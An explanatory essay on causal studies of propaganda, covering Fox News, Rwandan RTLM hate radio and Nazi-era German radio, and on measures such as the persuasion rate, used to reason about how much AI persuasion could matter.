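# Lessons from causal studies of propaganda for estimating AI persuasion risk

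## How economists measure the effect of propaganda

Propaganda is communication, true or false, through which an organised sender tries to influence a public's beliefs or actions in the sender's interest. Governments and political movements have broadcast it for about a century, and historians still disagree about how much it achieved. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, declared in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they did, without radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that some historians largely agree with him, while others think his boasts misled the profession.

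Over the past two decades, economists have studied the effect of propaganda by comparing similar, nearby towns where only one could receive a broadcast, because of something like a mountain ridge or a cable company's contract. If the two towns then vote differently, the broadcast is a plausible cause. Researchers have used this method to study voting, ethnic hatred and killing in places including Rwanda, Nazi Germany and Croatia after the Yugoslav wars.

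The same studies help estimate how much effect political persuasion by AI systems could have. They measure behaviour in whole populations, including people who never tuned in or who changed their minds but did not act. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure the answers people give soon after a chatbot conversation that the researchers arranged. The comparison is limited because a radio station, unlike a chatbot, sends everyone the same words and cannot reply to objections.

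### Why comparing listeners with non-listeners misleads

Comparing the beliefs of a station's audience with everyone else's can overstate the station's influence. In 2003, pollsters found that 33% of people who watched Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, wrongly believed that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, compared with 22% of all respondents. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) calculates that if the channel caused the whole gap, it had convinced about 14% of the viewers who would otherwise not have believed this. But people who already supported the war may have preferred Fox, in which case the channel convinced fewer than 14%, or none.

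In audience surveys from 2000, 37.5% of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans, against 26.2% of non-viewers. It is hard to tell whether Republicans were more likely to choose Fox or whether the channel, on air for four years by then, had made some of its viewers Republican. Comparing only viewers and non-viewers of the same party does not solve this problem, because the channel may have changed party loyalty itself.

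Causation can also run backwards. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) gives the example of a village whose head is bad at organising social groups. With little else to do, the villagers watch more television. A researcher who found that heavy viewers belong to few groups would wrongly attribute this to television rather than to the village head.

Comparing places instead of people avoids the problem that listeners choose what to hear, but broadcasters still choose where to transmit, and they put transmitters where the audience is. In Java, Indonesia's most populous island, stations placed them to serve a handful of big cities, so the villages with the best reception were also those nearest a city. Similarly, the towns Fox News had reached by 2000 were on average more than twice as large as those it had not. Places near cities differ from remote ones in schooling,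 income and much else that affects politics. A study therefore needs identification, meaning the part of its design that lets researchers treat a difference in outcomes as an effect rather than a coincidence.

### The signal-strength design

Olken used differences in reception caused by hills to study whether television and radio keep Indonesian villagers away from social activities such as neighbourhood associations and savings groups. The study was not about propaganda, but its method has since become the standard one for studying propaganda by radio.

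To estimate signal strength, the researcher first collects the location, height, power and frequency of each transmitter, from official records where these exist. Olken filled gaps in his records with the values of similar stations. In empty space, a signal would weaken with the square of the distance, but hills weaken it further, so the estimate must also account for terrain. Radio waves bend around a ridge to some extent, but they arrive weaker on the far side, and higher frequencies bend less.

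To calculate the loss, Olken used the Irregular Terrain Model, a program based on 1968 work by the engineers A. G. Longley and P. L. Rice. The program predicts how much of the signal is lost between two antennas, given the antennas, the frequency, some properties of the air and soil, and a map of the elevations in between. Olken ran it for every pair of transmitter and subdistrict (a unit of about 50,000 people in Java), subtracted the loss from the transmitter's power, and kept the strongest signal for each channel in each subdistrict. The predictions agreed well with reports from village heads. For all eleven national channels, the share of heads who said they could receive the channel rose steeply with the predicted signal.

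Predicted signal still depends on distance, though, and so on closeness to cities. Olken therefore ran the model a second time with an unobstructed line of sight, which gives what engineers call the free-space signal. Both numbers then go into one regression, in simplified form:

outcome = β × signal + γ × free-space signal + controls + district effect + error

Two subdistricts with the same free-space signal would receive a channel equally well on flat ground, so if one gets a worse picture, the terrain between it and the transmitter is responsible. The coefficient β measures how outcomes differ with the differences in reception that terrain happens to cause.

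A mountain village may have a different social life from a village on the plain regardless of television, so Olken controls for elevation, the direction the land faces, whether the subdistrict is on the coast, and distance and travel time to towns. The district effect limits comparisons to places within the same district, typically an area equal to a square 33 km on a side. In Java, this removes three quarters of the variation in the number of channels, leaving too little for the terrain model to be useful. Olken therefore relied on household-reported reception for the Java survey and used the model for a national dataset of some 2,000 subdistricts.

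A researcher can partly check whether the remaining variation is accidental. Olken tested whether the number of channels in the Java villages was correlated with any of 24 other characteristics, most of them measured before private television arrived. Three of them were, which is about what chance would produce at the significance level Olken used. One of the three was a concern because Olken was studying participation in groups, and villages with better reception were less likely to have had a social welfare group in 1990. After Olken dropped the two most extreme of the 155 subdistricts, none of the three correlations was statistically significant. In the remaining sample, each additional channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups in a village.

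### Placebo tests

A balance check covers only the characteristics researchers recorded, so they also run placebo tests, which look for an effect where the message could not have had one. If an effect appears anyway, something other than the message caused it.

The simplest check is to repeat the comparison for a period before the broadcasts began. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared American towns whose cable companies carried Fox News by 2000 with towns whose companies did not, relying on the haphazard timing of the cable deals. They then repeated the comparison for 1988–1992 and 1992–1996, before the channel existed. The towns that later got Fox News had not been shifting towards the Republicans relative to the others in either period.

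*Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) uses language as another check in its study of Croatian villages that happen to receive Serbian public radio. Villages with good reception might be nationalistic for an unrelated reason, such as lying in open country near the old front line. If so, reception of Hungarian radio, which also crosses the border but which very few Croats understand, should predict nationalist voting as well, but it did not.

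Germany allowed a stronger check because the content of radio broadcasts changed while the terrain that affected reception did not. News on the radio favoured the democratic government until January 1933, when Nazi propaganda replaced it. Adena and colleagues found that radio reduced the Nazi vote before the change and increased it afterwards. A fixed difference between towns with good and poor reception is unlikely to explain that reversal.

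These checks don't prove that the broadcast caused the effect. A placebo test on earlier elections will miss anything else that began to affect the same places at the same time as the broadcast. A null result from a small or noisy sample is weak evidence, since the test might have missed a real problem.

### Reception and exposure

So far the comparison has been between places with and without reception, meaning the ability to pick up a broadcast. Exposure means that people hear the broadcast, so a village with perfect reception has no exposure if nobody there listens to the station.

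Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that researchers too easily treat being able to receive a broadcast as evidence of listening to it. Most of the studies Danning reviews did check whether people listened. In the Croatian study's street survey, 87% of respondents in places where an ordinary receiver could pick up Serbian radio knew they could get it. Of all the respondents who said they could get it, 78% admitted to listening at least occasionally. In Java, each additional television channel was associated with 14 more minutes a day of television and radio combined, about 8% above the average. Danning's main complaint about the best-known study of radio in the Rwandan genocide is that it has no such check.

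The effect of reception is useful in itself. It measures how a place changed because the broadcast could reach it, counting people who ignored the broadcast or never tuned in. It doesn't isolate the effect on the people who heard it, so economists estimate that with an instrumental variable. This method finds something accidental that affected exposure (the instrument, here the signal) and uses only the part of exposure that it caused.

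In its simplest form, the method divides the effect of reception on votes by its effect on listening. Suppose reception raises a party's vote share by 2 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between percentages (a rise from 30% to 32% is 2 pp). Suppose it also raises the share of people who listen by 40 pp. If the signal affects votes only through listening, the whole gain comes from those 40 people in every hundred, and the effect on them is 2/0.4 = 5 pp. This estimate applies only to people who listen because the signal reaches them, not to enthusiasts who would find a way to hear the station anywhere or to people who would never tune in.

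The "only through listening" condition can fail. In Java, places with good television reception also tend to have good radio reception, and half of the 14 extra minutes were radio, so Olken attributes the results to the two media jointly. Instrumental-variable estimates are also less precise, because they discard much of the variation. When Olken used the method on national data to isolate the part of television reception due to terrain, the estimated drop in the share of people taking part in any social group grew from 2.4 pp to 8.0 pp per channel. The estimated effect on the number of types of organisation in a village shrank by almost two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Olken describes the two sets of results as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the direction of the effects but understates how much their sizes differ.

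### The persuasion rate

Knowing that one station gained a party 0.5 pp and another gained a different party 5 pp does not settle which was more persuasive. The second may just have had ten times the audience. DellaVigna and Kaplan proposed a common measure, the persuasion rate: the share of people exposed to a message, and not already doing what it asks, who do it because of the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the field, give it in this form:

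f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T stands for the treatment group, the people or places the message could reach, and C for the control group. The terms yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action the message promotes, and eT and eC are the shares exposed to the message. The term y0 is the share that would have taken the action without any message. The shares are written as fractions, and the 100 converts the result to a percentage.

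The first ratio is the division from the example above. The second factor adjusts for how many people were left to persuade. If 30% of voters already favoured the party, then

f = 100 × 0.02/0.40 × 1/0.70 ≈ 7%

so the broadcast won over about 7 in every 100 listeners who were not already supporters.

If some of the control group also heard the message, researchers can't observe y0 directly, so they usually substitute yC. DellaVigna and Gentzkow consider this acceptable when few people in the control group are exposed or when the effect is small. In the example, if a tenth of the control group had been listening, the true y0 would be 29.5% rather than 30%, and f would hardly change.

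The exposure gap matters far more. Here is the same 2 pp gain, with 30% already in favour, under different assumptions about the audience:

| Exposure gap (eT − eC) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| 100 pp | 2.9% |
| 80 pp | 3.6% |
| 40 pp | 7.1% |
| 20 pp | 14.3% |
| 10 pp | 28.6% |

The rows use the same votes and differ only in the researcher's estimate of who was listening, which is often the least reliable number in a study of historical broadcasts.

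Even with good modern data, DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates depended heavily on how they measured the audience. One measure counted anybody who recalled watching Fox News in the past week. The other, based on viewing diaries, counted only people who had watched for at least half an hour without a break. With the first, the channel persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending on which towns they compared. With the second, it persuaded 11 to 28%. Which range is better depends on whether a few minutes of idle viewing can change a vote, and that can't be determined from the data. Anyone who uses a persuasion rate in a forecast also has to use the definition of the audience it was calculated with.

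A small effect can also produce a high persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If 10% of voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. They warn against treating the rate as a constant of human nature, since it varies with the message's quality, the sender's incentives and what the audience already believed.

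Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, object to the formula itself. Its first ratio describes the people who listen because the signal reaches them. Its second factor describes the whole population. If those listeners differ from everybody else in their politics, the product is not the persuasion rate of any actual group. Jun and Lee show this with data from an experiment in which researchers gave people in Virginia free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. The subscriptions raised the reported Democratic vote by 5.0 pp and regular newspaper reading by only 6.4 pp, and about 70% of the control group had not voted Democratic. The formula then yields a persuasion rate of 110%, which is impossible. (The sample was small, 701 people, so noise is part of the trouble.)

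*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* proposes also reporting a lower bound, (yT − yC)/(1 − yC), which requires no audience data. Using it amounts to assuming that the message reached everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group, as in the top row of the table. For the *Washington Post* experiment, the lower bound is 7%, and the rate for the whole population could lie anywhere between that and 63%. For an experiment with door-to-door canvassing in New Haven, the usual formula gives 15.6% and the lower bound is 4.3%. The journal version of the paper concludes that the usual measure often overstates the true rate. The lower bound understates it, because people who never heard the message are counted among those the message failed to convince.

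*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee 2024) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Of 1,000 listeners in the example above, about 300 would have voted for the party anyway, and the broadcast wins over 50 of the other 700. It therefore persuaded 7% of the people open to persuasion. But 350 listeners end up voting for the party, and 14% of them did so because of the broadcast. The first figure is the right one for predicting what a message will do to a new audience. The second is for judging after the fact what share of a party's votes, or of a massacre's perpetrators, a radio station was responsible for.

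Both figures rest on the assumption that the message drives nobody away. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio drove people away in towns with little history of antisemitism. Suppose the broadcast in the example had won over 80 of the 700 and put off 30 of the 300. The net gain would still be 50 votes and the formula would still give 7%, but the message would have persuaded more than 11% of the people it could have persuaded.

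## Hate radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 of the country's Tutsi minority, as well as many people from the Hutu majority who opposed the killing. Throughout, a popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), urged its listeners to take part. Popular accounts often describe RTLM as a main cause of the genocide. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, compared radio there to the voice of God. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus collected many such claims and found that almost nobody had tested them. The main statistical test since then attributes about 10% of participation in the killing to the station, and researchers disagree about whether that figure is sound.

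### RTLM and its broadcasts

RTLM went on air in July 1993. Hutu hardliners founded it partly in reaction to the peace process between the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees. The two sides had been at war since 1990 and signed a peace agreement in August 1993. The station was officially private, but President Juvénal Habyarimana was one of its strongest backers, and one of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the agency that regulated the mass media. It also used staff and equipment from Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster. RTLM was much livelier than Radio Rwanda, with pop music, phone-ins and gossip, and it soon became the most popular station in the country.

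In its first nine months, RTLM presented Rwandan history as the oppression of Hutus by Tutsis. Its presenters blurred the line between the rebels and Tutsi civilians, often calling both *inyenzi* (cockroaches), and accused particular families of helping the RPF. On 6 April 1994, attackers shot down the president's plane. Extremists took over the government within days, and RTLM in effect became their voice. It now called openly for the extermination of the Tutsis. Presenters sometimes told listeners where to find particular people, or read out the licence plates of cars in which people were trying to escape.

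Much of this propaganda presented murder as self-defence. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, also stresses that the station told Hutus the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, but that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. The message amounted to "kill or be killed", and listeners had reason to believe it, because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide.

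### Comparing villages with better and worse reception

RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. The hardliners had a political base around Mount Muhe, so the founders may well have chosen these sites to reach likely supporters. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore used the signal-strength design. He compared villages only with others in the same commune (a larger administrative unit) and controlled for altitude, ruggedness and distance to the transmitter.

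A village's reception, in this study, is the share of its area where an ordinary receiver should be able to pick up RTLM. The average was only 19%, and just 104 of the 1,065 villages had reception in at least half of their area. (Rwanda had 1,513 villages, but many dropped out because their names did not match across records.)

Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation with the records of the *gacaca*, local courts that Rwanda set up to try people accused of taking part in the genocide. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people in a category for organisers, leaders and members of militias, and about 432,000 in a category for other killers and attackers. He calls the first category militia violence and the second individual violence.

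Villages with full reception had an estimated 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Hardly any villages had full reception, so a more realistic comparison uses the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. One SD of reception was about 22 pp of a village's area, and it raised participation by 12–13%. Participation rose by 13–14% for militia violence and 10–11% for individual violence. The estimate for individual violence is less certain because it is significant only at the 10% level, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least this large up to one time in ten.

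Within communes, radio reception was not significantly related to population, distance to roads and towns, or the direction of the slope. But the census data give ethnicity, schooling and wealth only for whole communes, so nobody can check whether the villages with better reception in a commune also had more Tutsi residents, and therefore more potential victims. This is probably the most important gap in the study's causal identification.

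Yanagizawa-Drott checked whether the result was an artifact of the court records by using a 1999–2000 household survey that had asked women how many of their children had died. Mortality among these children was higher where RTLM reception was better, but only in households that had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly among sons. The killers targeted men and boys in particular, which is consistent with this pattern. The survey did not record when or how the children died, and it included only mothers who had survived.

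### Radio Rwanda as a placebo

Yanagizawa-Drott used Radio Rwanda for a placebo test, much as the Croatian study used Hungarian radio, and found that reception had no significant effect. After the genocide, Radio Rwanda was the main outlet of the new, Tutsi-led government and might have encouraged witnesses to come forward for the trials. The placebo result makes it less likely that such encouragement distorted the trial data.

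But Radio Rwanda reached 86% of the average village, which left few poorly covered villages to compare. The test is still precise enough to rule out an effect as large as RTLM's on militia violence, but not on individual violence.

Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying "Radio Machete"*, a review of research on the broadcasts, point out that moderates gradually left Radio Rwanda and that it and RTLM were airing similarly extreme material by the time the genocide began. If so, Radio Rwanda makes a poor placebo, and its apparent lack of effect is hard to reconcile with the view that the words alone drove people to kill. Yanagizawa-Drott, however, describes Radio Rwanda as distrusted by listeners and largely inactive in the opening weeks because of power struggles. On the morning after the president's death, it apparently played only classical music, while RTLM carried the news.

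The overlap between the stations could also mean that the study underestimates RTLM's influence. Richards and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that RTLM increasingly used Radio Rwanda's airwaves. If so, many villages that could not receive RTLM's own signal still heard some of its programmes, and the difference between villages captures only part of RTLM's effect.

### Where the effect was larger

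Yanagizawa-Drott also found that RTLM's effect was weaker in communes where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. Where that share was 6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the estimated effect of full reception was about 50% weaker. The pattern for literacy was similar. One explanation is that literate people could read Rwanda's independent newspapers, of which there were at least 30.

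*Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda* (Nyseth Brehm, 2017) found that communes with more education had more killing. The two results are compatible, since one concerns the amount of violence and the other concerns how much radio added to it. But they count against the simple idea that schooling protected people from becoming killers.

The effect on individual violence was also weaker where Tutsis made up a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking a larger group seemed riskier. The effect on militia violence did not vary in this way, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect a smaller Hutu audience. These comparisons are suggestive, as Yanagizawa-Drott says, because they all use commune averages and only some are significant at the usual 5% level.

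### How the total reaches 51,000

To estimate how many people took part because of RTLM, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how many prosecutions each village would have had with no reception. For individual violence, the regression coefficient is 0.418, so a village with reception in a share *r* of its area should have had e^(0.418*r*) times as many prosecutions as without the station. At the average *r* of 0.185, that is about 1.08 times as many, so the station accounts for around 7% of the village's cases. Repeating this for every village with its actual reception and scaling up to the whole country gives 6.5%, or 28,000 people.

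Estimating RTLM's effect on militia violence takes a second step because the effect included spillovers, meaning effects on people who were not exposed to the broadcasts but were influenced by people who were. Militia violence in a village rose with RTLM reception in other villages up to 10 km away, whatever the village's own reception. Reception beyond 10 km made no detectable difference, and Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant spillovers for individual violence.

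| | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| Militia violence, direct effect | 77,269 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia violence, spillovers | (the same 77,269) | 16,470 | 21.3% |
| All violence | 509,826 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

The spillover row is the difference between two of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates, one with spillovers and one without. (The components add up to 30 more than the total because the figures are averages from simulations.)

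Among militias, then, the station had almost three times as much influence through neighbouring villages as through direct reception. An average village had about 4,850 people, while the villages within 10 km had a combined 96,600, so many more people nearby might have heard the station and passed its influence on. But per person reached, reception in the neighbouring villages had only about a fifth of the effect of reception in the village itself.

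Errors in the reception data would not explain the spillovers, even if they were much larger than is plausible. If the software misjudged a village's own reception, reception in nearby villages would partly reflect the true value and seem to have an effect of its own. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of a plausible size would produce a false coefficient of about 0.16, while the actual estimate was 2.04. A more serious limitation is that the commune, the terrain controls and the village's own reception together explain 96% of the variation in nearby reception, so the 16,000 figure depends on the remaining 4%.

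The total is also very uncertain. The simulations imply a 95% range of roughly 9,000 to 93,000 participants, or 2% to 18% of everyone prosecuted. More than half of the central estimate comes from individual violence, and the range for that effect just includes zero. The evidence that RTLM increased militia violence is considerably stronger.

### What the prosecutions measure

The courts counted people accused of crimes, some of whom may have been innocent. The figures don't show how many victims each person killed. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths if deaths were proportional to prosecutions, but calls this assumption speculative. It could easily be wrong, since militias and other armed groups were a small minority of the perpetrators but probably did most of the killing. If militias caused half of the deaths, the percentages in the table would imply that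 the station caused about 18% of deaths rather than 10%.

The militia label is also approximate. As Danning notes, the first category included officials, people who had urged or coerced others to take part, and people accused of rape. The courts also recorded crimes by where they took place, not by where the accused lived. A militia that heard RTLM at home and drove to the next village to kill would therefore be counted as a spillover, even if it persuaded nobody there.

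Errors in the records bias the estimate only if they are related to RTLM reception. Where the station caused more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse the killers, so the estimate could be too low. It could be too high if something about villages with good reception made prosecution easier. RTLM cannot have made prosecution easier by publicising the trials, because it stopped broadcasting in July 1994.

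### Did people listen where reception was good?

Danning's main objection, that the study has no data on listening, is correct. Danning also gives reasons to think that Rwandans listened far outside the areas with a good signal. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying portable radios to the fields and listening together in bars, in markets and at neighbours' homes. Witnesses at the international tribunal for Rwanda described similar habits among Rwandans. Rwandan farmers worked mostly on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. In one account that Danning repeats, a militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear and then climbed down to tell people what he had heard on RTLM.

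If this was common, villages with poor reception had more exposure than the study assumes, so the effect Yanagizawa-Drott measured came from a smaller difference in exposure between villages. Each unit of exposure must therefore have had a larger effect. The estimate of 51,000 would also be too low, because the calculation leaves out any influence the station had on villages without reception, except through nearby militias. The objection mostly suggests that RTLM had a larger effect than estimated, although Danning presents it as a reason to doubt that the station had much effect.

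In the decades before the genocide, however, the government had encouraged rural families to resettle on hillsides or in valley bottoms. Danning suggests that their choice may have depended on the local terrain. If so, the errors in measured reception would follow a pattern and could bias the result in either direction.

Danning also finds it suspicious that 34% of households owned a radio when only about 20% of the population could receive a signal. But the 20% is the share who could receive RTLM. Most people outside RTLM's range could hear Radio Rwanda, so they still had good reason to own a radio.

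Because there are no listening figures for RTLM, we can calculate only Jun and Lee's lower bound on its persuasion rate, not the ordinary rate. In the average village, the number of people prosecuted equalled about 8% of the population. Going from no reception to full reception would have added about 4.5 percentage points to that figure, which gives a lower bound of around 5% of all residents, including children. This estimate is rough because few villages had full reception and some perpetrators came from elsewhere.

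### Prediction and the commune-level result

Danning also reanalysed the data, which Yanagizawa-Drott had shared, to test whether knowing a village's RTLM reception helps predict how many prosecutions it had. Danning fitted the model on three quarters of the villages, used it to predict the remaining quarter, and repeated this with many different random splits. The full model correctly ranked two villages by number of prosecutions 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% when reception was left out. For militia violence, the figure was 63.7% with or without reception. For individual violence, it was 64.1% with reception and 63.5% without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

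Danning concludes that something is wrong, most likely with reception as a measure of listening. But the test was very unlikely to detect an effect as small as the one Yanagizawa-Drott estimated. Reception typically differed by about 12 percentage points between villages in the same commune, which by that estimate changes the number of prosecutions by 6%. The standard deviation of prosecutions overall was 85% of the average, so leaving reception out of the model would rarely change which of two villages it ranks higher, even if the effect is real. The result does rule out that RTLM reception largely determined where people killed, but Yanagizawa-Drott did not claim that.

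Nyseth Brehm's study is a more independent check, because it measured deaths instead of prosecutions. It covered 142 communes, each with between 100 and 55,000 deaths. There was more killing near the centre of the country, where state officials faced strong opposition, and where fewer people were married or formally employed. According to Danning, Nyseth Brehm found no significant association between killing and RTLM coverage, alone or combined with radio ownership.

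Comparing whole communes reintroduces the problem that Yanagizawa-Drott's design was meant to avoid. RTLM's stronger transmitter was in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and the advancing RPF stopped the killing earlier. Both differences would hide an effect of radio in a comparison between regions. The null result is therefore weak evidence against an effect within communes. It is a better reason to doubt the step from 51,000 participants to 50,000 deaths, which still has no direct evidence. An earlier study by Nyseth Brehm, also described by Danning, found that violence began sooner in communes with better RTLM coverage, so the station may have affected when the killing started more than how many people died.

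No other reanalysis of the village data appears to exist. For such a widely known result, that is thin support.

### What the perpetrators said

In 2002, Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators who had confessed and been sentenced, chosen at random in 15 Rwandan prisons. When asked whether radio had led them to take part, 85% of those who answered said no. Nobody named radio as the most important reason. Most described a group of local leaders and violent young men who went from house to house, or to markets and bars, and recruited other men in person.

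These interviews conflict less with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate than they may seem to. In the interviews, 15% of perpetrators said that radio led them to take part, which is more than the 10% in the statistical estimate. The two numbers measure different things, and prisoners may have wanted to blame the radio or please an interviewer, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But a man who joined because his neighbour recruited him would truthfully say that radio hadn't led him to take part, even if the neighbour had acted on what RTLM said. Yanagizawa-Drott uses Straus's interviews to explain the spillovers. Straus also found that the prisoners who said radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more often leaders, though they may have been the most extreme to begin with.

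Other research on recruitment fits the same pattern. Danning cites Lee Ann Fujii's finding that social ties mainly determined how people responded to the genocide, and Omar McDoom's finding that participants in one area clustered in particular households and neighbourhoods. In the commune McDoom studied, violence began almost two weeks after the president's death and one day after a visit by the new president. Within four days, the killers had murdered most of the local Tutsis. That looks like the result of in-person organising, but the commune had poor RTLM reception, so it provides little evidence about places the station reached.

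McDoom also argues that the violence did not spread outwards from Kigali. In an article by LSE, his university, he points out that it started at different times in different places, sometimes before the extremists had taken over the government and against the wishes of local officials. Pressure from below must have mattered in those places. This pressure is compatible with the station being responsible for a tenth of participation, but hard to reconcile with the idea that the population was waiting for orders from the radio.

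### Timing

Most of the killing took place in April, and Straus argues that the most extreme broadcasts came later. He found that, among 34 translated transcripts, those from mid-May onwards were consistently inflammatory, while those from the first month contained fewer calls to violence. The international tribunal's judgment against RTLM's founders lists only about ten cases in which an attack followed the broadcast of a name or place. Straus notes that even twenty times as many cases would account for a small fraction of the murders.

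An effect of 10% would be hard to believe if RTLM said little to encourage killing in April, but it is unclear what listeners heard during most of the decisive weeks. Only four of the 34 transcripts date from April, when most people died. Richards and colleagues found transcripts of 251 RTLM broadcasts in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but 147 had no available translation. Some of the existing translations are only excerpts of the worst passages.

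Because RTLM's true range was unknown, Straus also compared several guesses at it with the places where violence started first. One guess relied on testimony that Mount Muhe had the weaker of the two transmitters, but in Yanagizawa-Drott's data, which came from a Rwandan government agency, it was ten times as powerful as the one in Kigali. Even so, killing started early in most of the area that Straus assumed from that testimony. It also started early in many places outside that area, which shows that the genocide could begin without RTLM.

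Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published after Yanagizawa-Drott's study, still concludes that radio had "conditional and marginal effects", emboldening hardliners and reinforcing face-to-face recruitment. Whether 51,000 extra participants would count as marginal depends partly on what the word is taken to mean.

### What comparisons between villages miss

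Straus thinks radio helped hardliners across the country defeat moderates in the struggle for power. If so, it increased violence in villages both with and without reception. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison cannot detect such an effect, which would add to the 10%.

However, the estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed without RTLM. Dallaire asked for help to jam the station during the genocide. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and American officials decided against it. If they had agreed, the government might have moved the same presenters to Radio Rwanda or relied more on local officials, in which case jamming would have prevented less violence than the estimate suggests. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that the calculation leaves out such responses.

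### Persuasion, permission, threat and coordination

RTLM could have increased the killing in several ways. It may have persuaded Hutus that Tutsis were dangerous or less than human. It may have given permission to people who already wanted to kill or loot, by telling them nobody would punish them. It may have frightened reluctant men into joining. It may also have shown people that many others were about to attack, which made it safer to do the same. Permission and information about what others will do are both forms of coordination, in which a message changes behaviour without changing anyone's views.

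The broadcasts contained all of these messages, so a village that could receive one could receive the others. To tell persuasion from coordination, researchers would need to know whether attitudes towards Tutsis changed more in villages with reception. The court records only cover what people did, and nobody was surveying attitudes in April 1994. Straus found that prisoners who had listened to RTLM held more hostile views of Tutsis, but they may have chosen the station because they already held those views.

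Some of Yanagizawa-Drott's results suggest coordination. Militia violence hardly changed as radio reception rose from low levels, then increased sharply once it covered a large share of the village. This would happen if men joined a militia when they thought enough others would. But the estimates are imprecise, and persuasion could produce the same pattern if neighbours who had heard the same broadcast convinced each other. The spillovers between villages are just as ambiguous. Militias might have spread ideas to the next village, set an example by looting without punishment, or gone there to kill.

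The interviews give some further support to the coordination explanation. Several of Straus's respondents who denied that radio had influenced them said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. Those who said it had influenced them often explained that it told them what the authorities wanted. One of the killers Yanagizawa-Drott quotes described the enthusiasm of attackers from outside the village as "the toughest pressure the organization put on us".

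A private conversation with a chatbot resembles only part of what RTLM did. A chatbot might persuade someone that a minority is dangerous. It would have more difficulty convincing a man that his neighbours had all heard the same message, that the army was on his side, or that a militia would come for him if he stayed at home. If most of RTLM's effect came from those last three beliefs, the Rwandan figures are a poor guide to the effect of persuasion alone.

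They also come from a country where the state was already organising mass murder. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a comment on an early version of the study, made this point in defence of Straus, who holds that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Every village in the data shared that context, so comparing villages cannot show what effect RTLM would have had without it.

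## Radio before and after the Nazis took power in Germany

German radio gives a better test than RTLM of how much the content of a broadcast matters. RTLM's message was much the same wherever people in Rwanda could hear it, so comparing villages cannot show the effect of content. In less than five years, the same German network carried almost no politics, then news that favoured the democratic government, then Nazi propaganda. Germany held five parliamentary elections between 1928 and 1933, so Adena and colleagues could compare radio's effect on the Nazi vote under each kind of programme.

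### Two changes of content

Radio began in Germany in 1923 and 1924, when the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters. They offered concerts, operas, plays, poetry, lectures, sport and weather. The local news mostly covered matters such as shop prices and police appeals for witnesses.

The first change came in 1929, when German nationalists were campaigning for a referendum to renounce the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, responded by putting political news on the radio. It gave airtime to other parties but not to the Nazis or the Communists, and the news programmes consistently supported democracy and opposed extremists.

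The second change followed Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January 1933, which gave the Nazis control of the radio. Goebbels wrote in his diary that they would now "stage a masterpiece of propaganda". The Nazis had five weeks before the next election, the last in which other parties could compete.

| Parliamentary election | Politics on the radio | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Almost none | 2.6% |
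| September 1930 | Pro-government | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | Pro-government | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | Pro-government | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% |

The Nazis grew from a fringe party into the largest in Germany while radio broadcasts were slanted against them. The Depression and the collapse of support for the governing parties clearly mattered more than any effect the broadcasts had.

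### Estimating the effect in a flat country

Adena and colleagues measured radio by the share of subscribers in each locality, available for 1931 to 1933, and by the signal strength that the Irregular Terrain Model predicted for every locality from 1928 to 1938. Subscriptions are closer to actual exposure, so Danning's criticism of the Rwandan study, that it had no data on listening, applies much less here. The advantage of signal strength is that households could not choose it, whereas they chose whether to subscribe, and poor ones seldom had a radio.

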